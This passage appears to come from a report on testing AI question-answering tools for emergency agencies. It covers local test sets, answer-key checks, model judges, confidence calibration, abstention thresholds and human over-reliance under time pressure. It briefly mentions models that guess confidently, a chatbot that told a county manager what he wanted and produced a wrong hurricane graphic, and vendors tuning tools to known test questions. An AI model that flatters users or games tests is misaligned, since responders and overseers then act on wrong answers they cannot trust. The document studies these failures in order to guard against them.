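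Many of the citation errors were less serious than invented claims. Decostanzi and colleagues classified 3.0 percent of all citations as hallucinated and 4.5 percent as inferred, meaning the model had combined or interpreted its sources. But a planner can't tell an invented claim from a reasonable inference without opening the source. The answers that people rejected as irrelevant followed a common pattern, in which the model stated that the sources gave no clear answer and then speculated anyway.

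Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) test decisions rather than facts in *Can Large Language Models Effectively Support Decision-Making in Sudden Emergencies?* Their 1,179 test items range from yes-or-no judgments to complete emergency reports, and they also collected 3,406 emergency regulations. They report that decisions became more reliable when their software supplied the model with relevant rules and constrained its reasoning. This suggests a way to score questions with no single right answer. Competent commanders may disagree about whether to evacuate a street, but an expert can still check whether the tool's recommendation breaks a written rule.

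### What a local test set must contain

None of these tests covers the conditions in which a crew would use the tool. Chen and colleagues varied how relevant their distractors were, but not how old they were. They used only English text, and they always included the right passage whenever they supplied documents. The other tests used written questions as well, and most of those were well formed. The agency has to fill these gaps itself:

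| Kind of question | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated bulletin | Is the high school shelter open? (The files hold yesterday's list and today's.) | Today's status, with the time of the list |
| Contradictory bulletins | Is Route 9 open? (The county and the state police disagree.) | Both reports, with their times, and whom to call |
| Local place name | Which shelter is nearest the old mill? | The shelter locals would mean, or a request for an address |
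| Units | How many kilometres downwind for a small chlorine spill at night? | About 1.4 kilometres, with the word "downwind" |
| Garbled speech | How far for UN ten-seventeen? (The transcript reads 1070.) | A request to confirm the chemical |
| Other language | The chlorine question in Spanish | The same distances as in English |
| No answer | Does this shelter take dogs? (No document mentions it.) | A reply that the files don't cover this, and whom to call |

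Outdated material needs the most care. The agency can ask each question twice, once with only the current document in the files and once with an old edition added. Any difference between the two sets of answers then comes from the old edition.

Warnings are particularly difficult because they change while people are asking about them. Suppose a tsunami centre issues a warning at three o'clock, reduces it to an advisory at seven and cancels it at nine. Each bulletin was correct when it came out, and all three share most of their words. If the tool applies one coast's nine o'clock cancellation to another coast where the warning still stands, people there may go back to the beach. The agency can test for this by replaying the bulletins from a past event in order and asking the same question about several places after each one.

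For place names, the best source is again the agency's own call records, since outsiders won't know that two roads share a name or that everyone calls the community centre by the name of a shop that closed years ago. The agency's own abbreviations and date formats are worth including too, because Zhao and colleagues found date errors.

If the tool takes spoken questions, staff should read the test questions over the radios and phones that crews use, with an engine running, and put the audio through the transcription software that the tool uses. Over a bad radio link, UN 1017 (chlorine) sounds almost like UN 1070 (nitrous oxide). Typing misspelled questions wouldn't reproduce this kind of error, because transcription software usually turns a misheard word into another correctly spelled one.

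A fluent speaker should write the questions in other languages rather than translate the English ones word for word, and should check that the replies keep the numbers and negatives. If crews will send photographs, these need a separate test. *DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 4,405 questions about disaster images. The models did well on yes-or-no questions but had trouble with counting and quantities.

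The agency can create questions with no answer by removing the relevant page from a copy of the files and asking the question anyway. It should also include leading questions, such as "The gas has cleared by now, right?", because neutral questions would not reveal a chatbot's tendency to give users what they want. In October 2026, an Alabama county manager published a wrong hurricane graphic from a chatbot that had done what the manager wanted.

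The agency should not show the vendor the test questions, because the vendor could then adjust the tool to answer them correctly. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues do not publish their questions and answers, so that developers can't train future models on them.

### Checking the answer key

A wrong answer key can make a good tool fail or a bad one pass. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* reports that the old labels in MedSafe-Dx, a test of medical advice from language models, disagreed with the reference on 37 of 142 decided cases. The developers replaced the labels with written rules, each with a source, and had reviewers judge 250 new cases without seeing the rules' answers. The new key failed three of the criteria the developers had set beforehand. They then set aside the group of cases that caused most of the problems and repeated the test on another 250, where the key met five of the six criteria.

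Datasets from respected sources can be wrong too. Zhao and colleagues found that a public dataset had labelled 67 aerial photographs of fires as smouldering or free of fire. The dataset applied the fire label only above 200 degrees Celsius, but its temperature readings could not go higher than about 187.

An agency can use a simpler check for a few hundred questions. Two people who know the subject separately write the correct answer to each question and record the document, edition and line it comes from. They then compare answers and settle each difference before testing the tool. If they can't agree on an answer, the agency's own staff would answer that question inconsistently, and the agency should fix the procedure or take the question off the approved list.

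### When a language model can score the answers

An ordinary program can score many answers without a human or a language model, by comparing a distance, a UN number or whether a road is open with the answer key. Zhao and colleagues scored their whole test this way. The program must check the unit and the instruction as well as the number, or it will accept "evacuate 200 feet" when only the number is right.

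Written advice is harder to compare with a known correct answer, so researchers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade it. A judge costs far less than an expert, but the evidence that it can spot dangerous answers is weak. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a test of an offline first-aid assistant, used four judges from four developers to score 41 answers and flag dangerous advice, such as removing a tourniquet or giving water to an unconscious person. For one version of the assistant, 16 of the 41 answers were flagged by at least one judge, but only 6 were flagged by all four. The measured rate of dangerous answers was therefore 39 percent if one judge's flag was enough, or 15 percent if all four had to agree.

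Judges can also be too lenient. Decostanzi and colleagues had a model judge whether answers were relevant and compared its judgments with people's. The model accepted 97.1 percent of the answers that people accepted, but people rejected about 30 percent of the answers the model accepted. (These rates imply that people accepted only about two-thirds of the answers in this comparison, which doesn't fit the 86.3 percent the paper reports elsewhere.) The paper calls the agreement high, but accepting bad answers is the worst fault a judge can have when an agency is looking for critical errors.

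A judge may also be biased towards models from its own developer. Thomas and colleagues used a Google model to score written answers, and another Google model scored highest. Experts checked a sample and found that the judge's scores closely matched human grading, but the researchers did not test directly for this bias. An agency can avoid the problem by choosing a judge from a different developer than the tool's model.

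Comparing average scores is a poor way to audit a judge. In the check by Surana and colleagues, the judge gave GPT-4o's replies an average of 69.3 percent and the technician gave them 68.8, yet the two disagreed on nearly one reply in four. The averages were close because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. Overall agreement can also mislead. If 10 answers out of 1,000 contain a critical error, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 99 percent of the time but misses all 10 errors.

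A better way to audit the judge is to test it on planted errors. An expert takes correct answers and changes one thing in each, such as swapping the day and night distances, turning feet into miles or deleting "downwind". The expert then mixes them with unaltered answers. By the same calculation used for the tool, a judge that catches 59 out of 59 independent planted errors probably misses fewer than 5 percent of similar errors. The planted errors should include real ones from earlier tests, because invented errors may be easier to spot. The expert should grade the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

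Even a judge that passes this audit can't replace experts on critical questions. To show that the answers it accepted meet a 1 percent limit, experts would have to read as many of those answers as they would need to read to test the tool without a judge. The test that allows one error requires 473 answers, which would take one expert about 40 hours at five minutes each. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend before anyone acts on the tool's evacuation distances.

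A judge is more useful for questions where a mistake does little harm, and for repeat tests. When the vendor updates the model, the judge can compare each new answer with the one that experts approved and flag any that differ in substance. Experts read the flagged answers first. For critical questions, they also read the unflagged answers before the agency relies on the new version, because the judge may have missed a change.

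## Using confidence signals and letting the tool decline to answer

If a tool answers 98 percent of its test questions correctly, a crew still cannot tell from that figure which of its answers in the field are wrong. A confidence score, a number attached to each answer, is meant to indicate which ones are more likely to be wrong. The agency can show the score to responders. It can also set a threshold below which the tool declines to answer (abstention) and sends the responder to another source. Both uses depend on the score being lower when the answer is wrong.

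### Where the score comes from

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing a likely one. For the distance downwind of a small chlorine spill at night, it might give 85 percent to "0.9" and 10 percent to "0.2". Software can use these probabilities as a confidence score with almost no extra computation. However, they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts, so a model might split its probability between "0.9 miles" and "1.4 kilometres" even though both are correct. Some vendors also don't release the probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could obtain them for only one of the three models in *I-CALM*, a study of how to get models to decline to answer.

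The simplest alternative is to ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer. Any model can provide this stated confidence, but it generates the rating the same way as the rest of its text, with no guarantee that the rating is accurate.

Software can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) used ten answers per question. Repetition costs money and may take longer, and a model can repeat the same mistake. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 graduate-level science questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 142 questions, but were wrong on 12 of them. If an agency's files contain an outdated distance table, ten answers based on it will probably all give the outdated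 distance.

The last option is a separate checker, usually a second model that looks for faults in the answer. Sedoc and colleagues told a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to challenge each answer at least once before accepting it. It accepted 65 percent of the answers, and 89.9 percent of these were right, compared with 60.9 percent of the rest. Accepting only answers that were unanimous across repeated runs did slightly better, since 91.5 percent of these were right and there were more of them. But the checker rejected 8 of the 12 wrong unanimous answers. Of the 107 answers that both methods approved, 96.3 percent were right, so an agency that can run both should consider combining them.

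### Calibration

A score is well calibrated if answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. To measure this, testers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 516 | 86% | 0.09 |
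| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(600 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.094

This tool's confidence scores are about 9 percentage points too high on average. The agency can correct them by recalibrating, which means replacing each score with the share of answers at that score that were right on a separate set of questions. An answer with a raw score of 95 percent would then show 86 percent.

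Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared several scores on 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, using four models that included GPT-4o. The ranges below run from the best model to the worst:

| Score | Calibration error | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.16–0.27 | 0.53–0.60 |
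| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.001–0.032 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Word probabilities | 0.24–0.39 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Word probabilities, recalibrated | 0.03–0.11 | 0.63–0.75 |

Recalibration greatly reduced the calibration error of both scores, and recalibrated stated confidence had the lowest error of all. However, a low calibration error doesn't mean that a score can separate right answers from wrong ones. The last column measures that ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Stated confidence was barely above 0.5, and recalibration can't improve this result because it keeps the scores in the same order. In the invented example, 776 of the 1,000 answers were right, so a tool that attached 77.6 percent to every answer would have a calibration error of zero, but its score would be useless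 for finding the wrong answers.

These four models are older than the best current ones and answered from memory, so the exact numbers may not apply to a new tool with retrieval. The agency should still ask a vendor for both measures. Even with a good calibration error of 0.03, confidence scores are off by three percentage points on average, so an agency that tolerates critical errors in 1 percent of answers can't rely on them. It has to count the errors among the answers that would reach responders.

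### Trading answers for fewer errors

The share of questions that a tool answers rather than declines is its coverage. (This is not the same as the coverage of key points in open answers.) A stricter threshold usually lowers both the error rate and the coverage. Zong and colleagues measured the trade with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, on questions about obscure facts. Whenever the model declined, they made it give a best guess afterwards, which showed how many right answers it had held back:

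| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about declining | 97% | 53.3% | 0.6% |
| Answer only above a level of stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 17.8% |
| Decline when unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |

Telling the model to decline when unsure cut its error rate by more than half, but the model also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Declining to answer can make a good tool safer, but it was not enough to make this model fit to give evacuation distances, because more than one in five of the answers it still gave were wrong.

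How many right answers are worth giving up depends on the harm from a wrong one. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a scoring rule that an agency could borrow. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ, and declining scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

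so the tool should answer only when p is greater than τ. If the agency thinks a wrong evacuation distance does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, compared with opening the guidebook, then τ is 0.99. For a question where a mistake does only four times as much harm, τ is 0.8.

The agency should have separate software compare the score with this threshold rather than instruct the model to do it, because the effect of an instruction varies between models and could change with the next model update. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage confident. On questions where GPT-4o's recalibrated word probability was 80 percent, it declined half the time when the instructed threshold was only 46 percent. DeepSeek's model did so at about 76 percent, close to the 80 percent expected if it followed the instruction. With the same wording, Google's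 Gemma 3 declined fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. When Zong and colleagues told models to decline if unsure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70 percent of questions and a small Llama model answered 0.2 percent.

By default, many leading models guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model failed to get right, this is the share it answered incorrectly instead of declining or answering in part. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 3,000 questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest rate on the version introduced in October 2026 as 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

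Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall results, with 79 percent of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12 percent wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9 percent. This means it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this share was 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the test's earlier version, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

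So the most knowledgeable model does not have the lowest guessing rate. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, because the very small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to build models that try to answer every question.

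These rates measure general knowledge, not how often a tool invents an answer when the agency's files contain none. To measure that, the agency should separately score the no-answer questions in its own test.

### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed limit

Suppose the agency has a score that separates right from wrong answers reasonably well. Dong and Shinnou describe a way to turn it into a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. It works with any score, calibrated or not, because it uses the score only to rank answers:

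1. Before seeing any results, the agency fixes the highest error rate it will accept, how certain it wants to be of meeting it, and a short list of candidate thresholds.
2. It runs the tool on questions that nobody used to build or adjust it. For each answer, it records the score and whether experts found a critical error.
3. For each candidate threshold, it counts the answers that score at least that high (n) and the wrong ones among them (k).
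4. It calculates an upper bound on the true error rate for those answers.
5. It chooses the threshold that lets the most answers through while keeping the upper bound within the limit. If no threshold does, this tool and score can't meet the limit on the evidence available.

The upper bound in step 4 extends the calculation behind the rule of three to any number of errors. It is the error rate p that satisfies

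Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are wrong. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. If 600 answers score above the threshold and 6 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 1 percent but the upper bound is 1.96 percent. An agency with a 1 percent limit would have to reject this threshold, even though the test result is exactly 1 percent.

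Dong and Shinnou also tried a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln 20 / 2n) to the observed rate. For the same 600 answers, it gives a bound of 6.0 percent. Both bounds are valid, but the Hoeffding formula doesn't account for how little the results vary when errors are rare. A vendor who uses it will need far more test questions to support the same claim.

Trying several thresholds calls for a correction. Each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so with four thresholds the chance that at least one is too low could reach 20 percent, and the agency may pick that one because it looks good. The remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of thresholds on the list. With four thresholds, each bound must then hold with 98.75 percent confidence. Here is an invented test of 1,000 questions:

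| Lowest score allowed | Answers let through | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound, one threshold | Upper bound, corrected for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 1.45% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 1.96% | 2.35% |
| 0.90 | 750 | 15 | 2.0% | 3.06% | 3.48% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 5.25% | 5.72% |

With a limit of 2 percent, the correction would raise the agency's chosen threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 and halve the coverage, from 60 to 30 percent of questions. Testing 20 candidate thresholds would raise the bound for the second row to 2.76 percent, so the agency should keep its list of candidates short. For a limit of 1 percent, the agency needs 299 error-free answers above the threshold if it tests one candidate, 437 if it tests four, and 597 if it tests twenty. The test must include more questions than these totals because the tool will decline some of them.

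Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this division, but their experiments leave it out. They justify the omission by citing fixed-sequence testing, in which the tester tries thresholds in a set order and stops at the first one that fails. That method is valid without the division, but their published algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure. It checks every score in the data and keeps the most permissive one that passes. In one experiment, they split the questions at random 100 times, using half to choose a threshold and half to test it. With a 5 percent limit and the model Vicuna-13B, the software found a threshold in only 14 of the splits, and the answers it let through in the test halves were wrong 5.5 percent of the time on average. Chance could explain some of the excess, because the splits reuse the same questions, but the result is still a reason to include the division or stop at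 the first failure.

In most of the experiments, the average error rate stayed below the limit, but the models answered fewer questions. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 8.8 percent of trivia questions wrong when it answered all of them. To meet a 5 percent limit, it had to decline 38 percent of them. The lowest limit tested was 5 percent, so the experiments don't show how many questions the models could still answer at the 1 percent or 0.1 percent limit that an agency might require for evacuation distances.

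The guarantee also covers only the average across all the answers that pass, so the agency needs a separate threshold and separate test questions for the critical group.

### When the disaster differs from the test

The proof assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions and that the model and its settings stay the same. A disaster can easily break the first assumption. A county might set its threshold using three years of ordinary calls and then face a hurricane in which bulletins contradict each other and visiting crews use unfamiliar abbreviations. A score of 0.95 that meant one error in a hundred on an ordinary night might mean one in ten during the hurricane, and users would not see the difference on the screen.

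Terven and colleagues measured the effect of a much smaller change. They adjusted confidence scores for Qwen3-14B on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and then applied them unchanged to another, NQ-Open. They tried a simple filter based on the model's own judgment of its answer and a checker they had trained on 8,000 examples. The results combine thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong |
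|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Both methods declined more often on the new questions, as they should, but not nearly often enough. At the 0.85 threshold, at most 15 percent of the answers that a well-calibrated checker lets through should be wrong. For the trained checker, 11.3 percent were wrong on TriviaQA and 33.8 percent on NQ-Open. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower, because the automatic grading marked some correct answers wrong when they were worded differently. After Terven and colleagues corrected a sample of the grades, the checker still scored no better under their rule on NQ-Open than a tool that declines every question.

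When the subject changes, the answers a checker accepts can even be right less often than those it doesn't accept. When Sedoc and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its Haiku checker to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder test, only 15.2 percent of the accepted answers were right, 7 percentage points lower than for the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could challenge answers on familiar subjects but accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Stronger pairs of models did better. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, 59.0 percent of accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0 percent of the rest. Engineering was the only subject where that pair's accepted answers were right less often than the others. This may be chance, since there were only 25 engineering questions, but a good overall result doesn't guarantee a good result in each subject.

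Several steps reduce the risk, though none restores the guarantee. The agency can include questions from unusual events in the test. Terven and colleagues cite earlier work in which a confidence adjustment improved when it included examples from other kinds of data. If the agency's records cover six past disasters, it can also set the threshold on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each disaster has been the test case. The worst of the six results is a better guide to the next disaster than the average.

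During an event, the agency can track the share of questions the tool answers rather than declines without needing an answer key. In Terven and colleagues' test, that share fell by about half for the simple filter when the questions changed. A similar sudden fall is a good reason to suspend the tool for critical questions, although a steady share doesn't prove that the threshold still works. In a disaster that lasts weeks, experts could also score recent answers and set a new threshold. Scoring 299 answers, the minimum for a 1 percent limit, would take about 25 hours, so the new threshold wouldn't be ready on the first night.

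### How people react to displayed uncertainty

There is only weak evidence that showing responders the score helps, although it seems an easier option because the tool can answer everything and leave people to judge. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 American adults eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared chatbot answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. A quarter saw no confidence information. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind the words with the lowest confidence.

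The shaded words made people agree with the chatbot more often, on 73.0 percent of questions compared with 67.4 percent in the group without scores. The step-by-step diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link on 31.8 percent of questions instead of 55.7 percent, and searched the web on 24.7 percent instead of 34.2 percent. The percentage for the whole answer didn't reliably change agreement or checking, though it made people less confident in their own final answers.

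No display reliably improved accuracy. People got 65.7 percent of questions right without scores, and between 61.7 and 64.8 percent with them. Every group accepted roughly half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, it saved them effort but did not improve their judgments.

The drop in link clicks is large enough to take seriously, while the rise in agreement is modest and less certain. The experiment also can't separate the effect of each display's design from the effect of its scores, because the shading used word probabilities and the other two displays used stated confidence. The model was GPT-4o mini, whose scores may have been too high on wrong answers, and better scores might have helped more. The participants did not work in medicine and were not dealing with an emergency.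 A trained crew could react differently and would have less time to study a diagram.

### Choosing a display for someone in a hurry

A numerical confidence score is the most precise display but probably the least useful to a call-taker. Few people would act differently at 94 percent than at 97, and the difference may be smaller than the calibration error. The score also looks just as exact when conditions have changed and it no longer means what it did in the test. Numerical scores make more sense for planners, who can compare answers and decide which to check first.

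Colour takes less time to read, but someone who sees two red words may assume that the rest of the answer is sound, which would fit the higher agreement in the experiment. A single green or amber mark for the whole answer avoids that problem, but a crew that sees green may still skip the guidebook. Colour is also lost when somebody reads the answer out over the radio, and some responders can't tell red from green.

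The tool can express doubt in a plain phrase that is read aloud with the answer. In an earlier experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "There is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect. A phrase that names the doubt, such as "Night distance. Confirm that the spill is small," is even more useful because the crew can act on it in seconds. If every answer carries a general warning, the crew has nothing specific to check and will probably stop noticing it.

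A refusal requires the least judgment from responders, who don't have to interpret a percentage while gas is spreading. The agency has already decided, with time to review test results, that an answer with such a low confidence score is too risky to use. However, refusals mean that the tool answers fewer questions and crews lose a few seconds, and if it declines too often, crews will stop asking. A refusal also needs to name another source, such as the guidebook's distance table, or the crew may rephrase the question until the tool answers.

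For critical questions at a call-taker's desk or a leak, the best default is for the tool to decline to answer when its confidence is below a tested threshold. Answers above the threshold should appear without a confidence score, but with any condition the crew can confirm, such as the size of the spill. Planners can also see the score, next to the source passage they would use to check the answer. If the agency can't find a threshold that meets its limit for a group of questions, the tool should not answer them, because showing its uncertainty instead would leave the problem to the person with the least time to solve it.

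## Checking and overriding an answer in the time available

A confidence threshold holds back some wrong answers, and responders have to catch the rest before they act. How many they catch depends on what they can check an answer against, how long they have, and whether they reject an answer that looks wrong.

### What people catch when they check

At the Australian research agency CSIRO, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how well people check a language model's answers. They asked 162 American adults to judge 15 answers about details in three news articles on threatened animals. The details included where a study took place and what it recommended. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. A model had been told to make these wrong answers plausible, and a researcher had edited them to match the style of the right ones. Each participant could check the answers against one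 kind of evidence: the full article, the three paragraphs that search software ranked as most relevant, or an explanation written by a language model.

| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Judgments correct | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Right answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
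| Model-written explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates worked out from the group averages. If people accept a share w of the wrong answers and reject a share f of the right ones, then

acceptance = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.3(2w − 1). For the explanations, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about 0.60.

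The three accuracy figures are close enough that chance could explain the differences, but people made different kinds of errors depending on what they read. Those who read explanations accepted about three wrong answers in five and almost never rejected a right one. Those who read passages caught about four wrong answers in five but also rejected nearly one right answer in six.

The explanations did badly partly because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would judge whether each answer was correct. The model did sometimes explain why an answer was wrong instead of justifying it. A model told to look for faults might help more, and Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer. Until a vendor has shown that its explanations help people catch errors, an agency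 should display the source passage instead. Participants showed little sign of noticing that the explanations did badly. They trusted the explanations about as much as other participants trusted the passages, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments.

In an exploratory analysis, the effect of the evidence also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, accuracy was similar whatever evidence people had. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They may also have been more accurate than people with passages, but chance could explain that difference. This pattern makes sense for emergency work. An evacuation distance is in one row of a table, so one passage is enough to check it. A planner who asks which critical tasks are due today should open the whole plan, because a retrieved passage won't show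 a task it leaves out.

The participants were members of the public with no timer and nothing at stake. Irons and colleagues also replaced people who didn't open the evidence, so the results show what checking achieves when people do it. The times cover only correct judgments. In the explanation group, roughly 15 percent of those judgments were that an answer was wrong, so 25.4 seconds is mostly the time people took to agree with a right answer.

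### When errors are rare

An agency would not adopt a tool that was wrong 30 percent of the time. If 20 answers in 1,000 were wrong and people checked at the same rates as in the experiment, those shown passages would accept about 4 of the 20 wrong answers and reject about 155 of the 980 right ones. Those shown explanations would accept 12 wrong answers and reject about 19 right ones.

The same rates probably wouldn't hold, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, when only one case in a hundred had cancer, experts reading mammograms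 missed cancers that they found when half the cases had cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and describes the effect as stubborn.

The direction of the effect probably carries over, but its size may not, because searching an image is different from comparing a number with a table. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, clinicians are less able to notice the failures of highly accurate software, and neither training about automation bias nor prompts to verify have helped much. A banner that tells crews to check every answer is therefore unlikely to help much.

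### Checking against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether a timer makes people accept more bad advice. Participants used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some people saw its advice at once, while others saw it only after making their own decision, which they could then change.

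In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Among those who saw the advice at once, over-reliance (here, accepting a wrong or second-best recommendation) rose from 51 to 56 percent under the timer, which could be chance. People who had worked against the timer kept up the faster pace after it disappeared, and this blurred the comparison. In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each of 316 people either a timer throughout or none at all:

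| When the advice appeared | Over-reliance, untimed | Over-reliance, timed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Average score, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 41% | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| After the person's own decision | 36% | 44% | 55 | 76% |
| Never | – | – | 44 | 51% |

This time the rise from 41 to 59 percent was larger than chance would explain. Asking people to decide first kept over-reliance lower, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and didn't reliably improve their scores. Scores may not have improved because people who have committed to an answer also turn down good advice. Under the timer, people without any advice did far worse than people with an often faulty adviser (bottom row), which is a reason not to make the tool too hard to use.

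The participants were lay people solving puzzles. The later studies of professionals come mostly from medicine. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The staff did this first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

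People's estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. But when its advice was wrong, they changed 38 judgments from right to wrong, while they changed only 29 from wrong to right when its advice was right. These judgments were measured against a 25 percent threshold that matters for genetic testing. The harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 each, or 7 percent of estimates. With the countdown, however, the estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, the weight people gave to the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, on a scale where 1 means adopting it completely.

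The 7 percent is a share of all estimates, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often people followed bad advice when they received it. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between two guesses made two weeks apart. With so few cases, the study is stronger evidence that a countdown makes professionals rely on the machine's advice than that a countdown leaves the number of errors unchanged.

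Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a similar pattern among 129 lay people. Participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, made a first decision, and then saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3 percent of the time. They followed the system more when they had seen the faces for less time, but they did not accept its errors significantly more often. Each person saw only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed such an increase.

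Professionals can follow wrong advice even when they are not being timed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest. An emergency crew could come to trust an AI in the same way after a month of correct answers to routine questions.

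It is less clear when in the decision the extra seconds help most. *From 911 to Hospital* cites studies in which people followed advice less blindly when they had enough time to consider it, but Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with less time to consider the advice usually relied on it less. None of these studies tested trained responders checking a language model's answers during an emergency. The closest evidence from live emergency calls is a randomised trial in Copenhagen, which tested alerts rather than answers.

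### Doubt that doesn't lead to action

Making people more sceptical isn't enough if they have no time to act on their doubts. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, software that splits a model's answer into claims and matches each claim to evidence in the source papers. They tested it with 26 NASA researchers, who edited model-written drafts both with PaperTrail and with ordinary source links. The researchers' trust in the model fell from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale when they used PaperTrail, but they left about three-quarters of the draft unchanged with either tool.

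More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task. One wrote that the short time had made them depend on the AI more and check its results less. Slow software and a cluttered screen also hindered participants, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time, but it does show that experts can trust an answer less and still use it.

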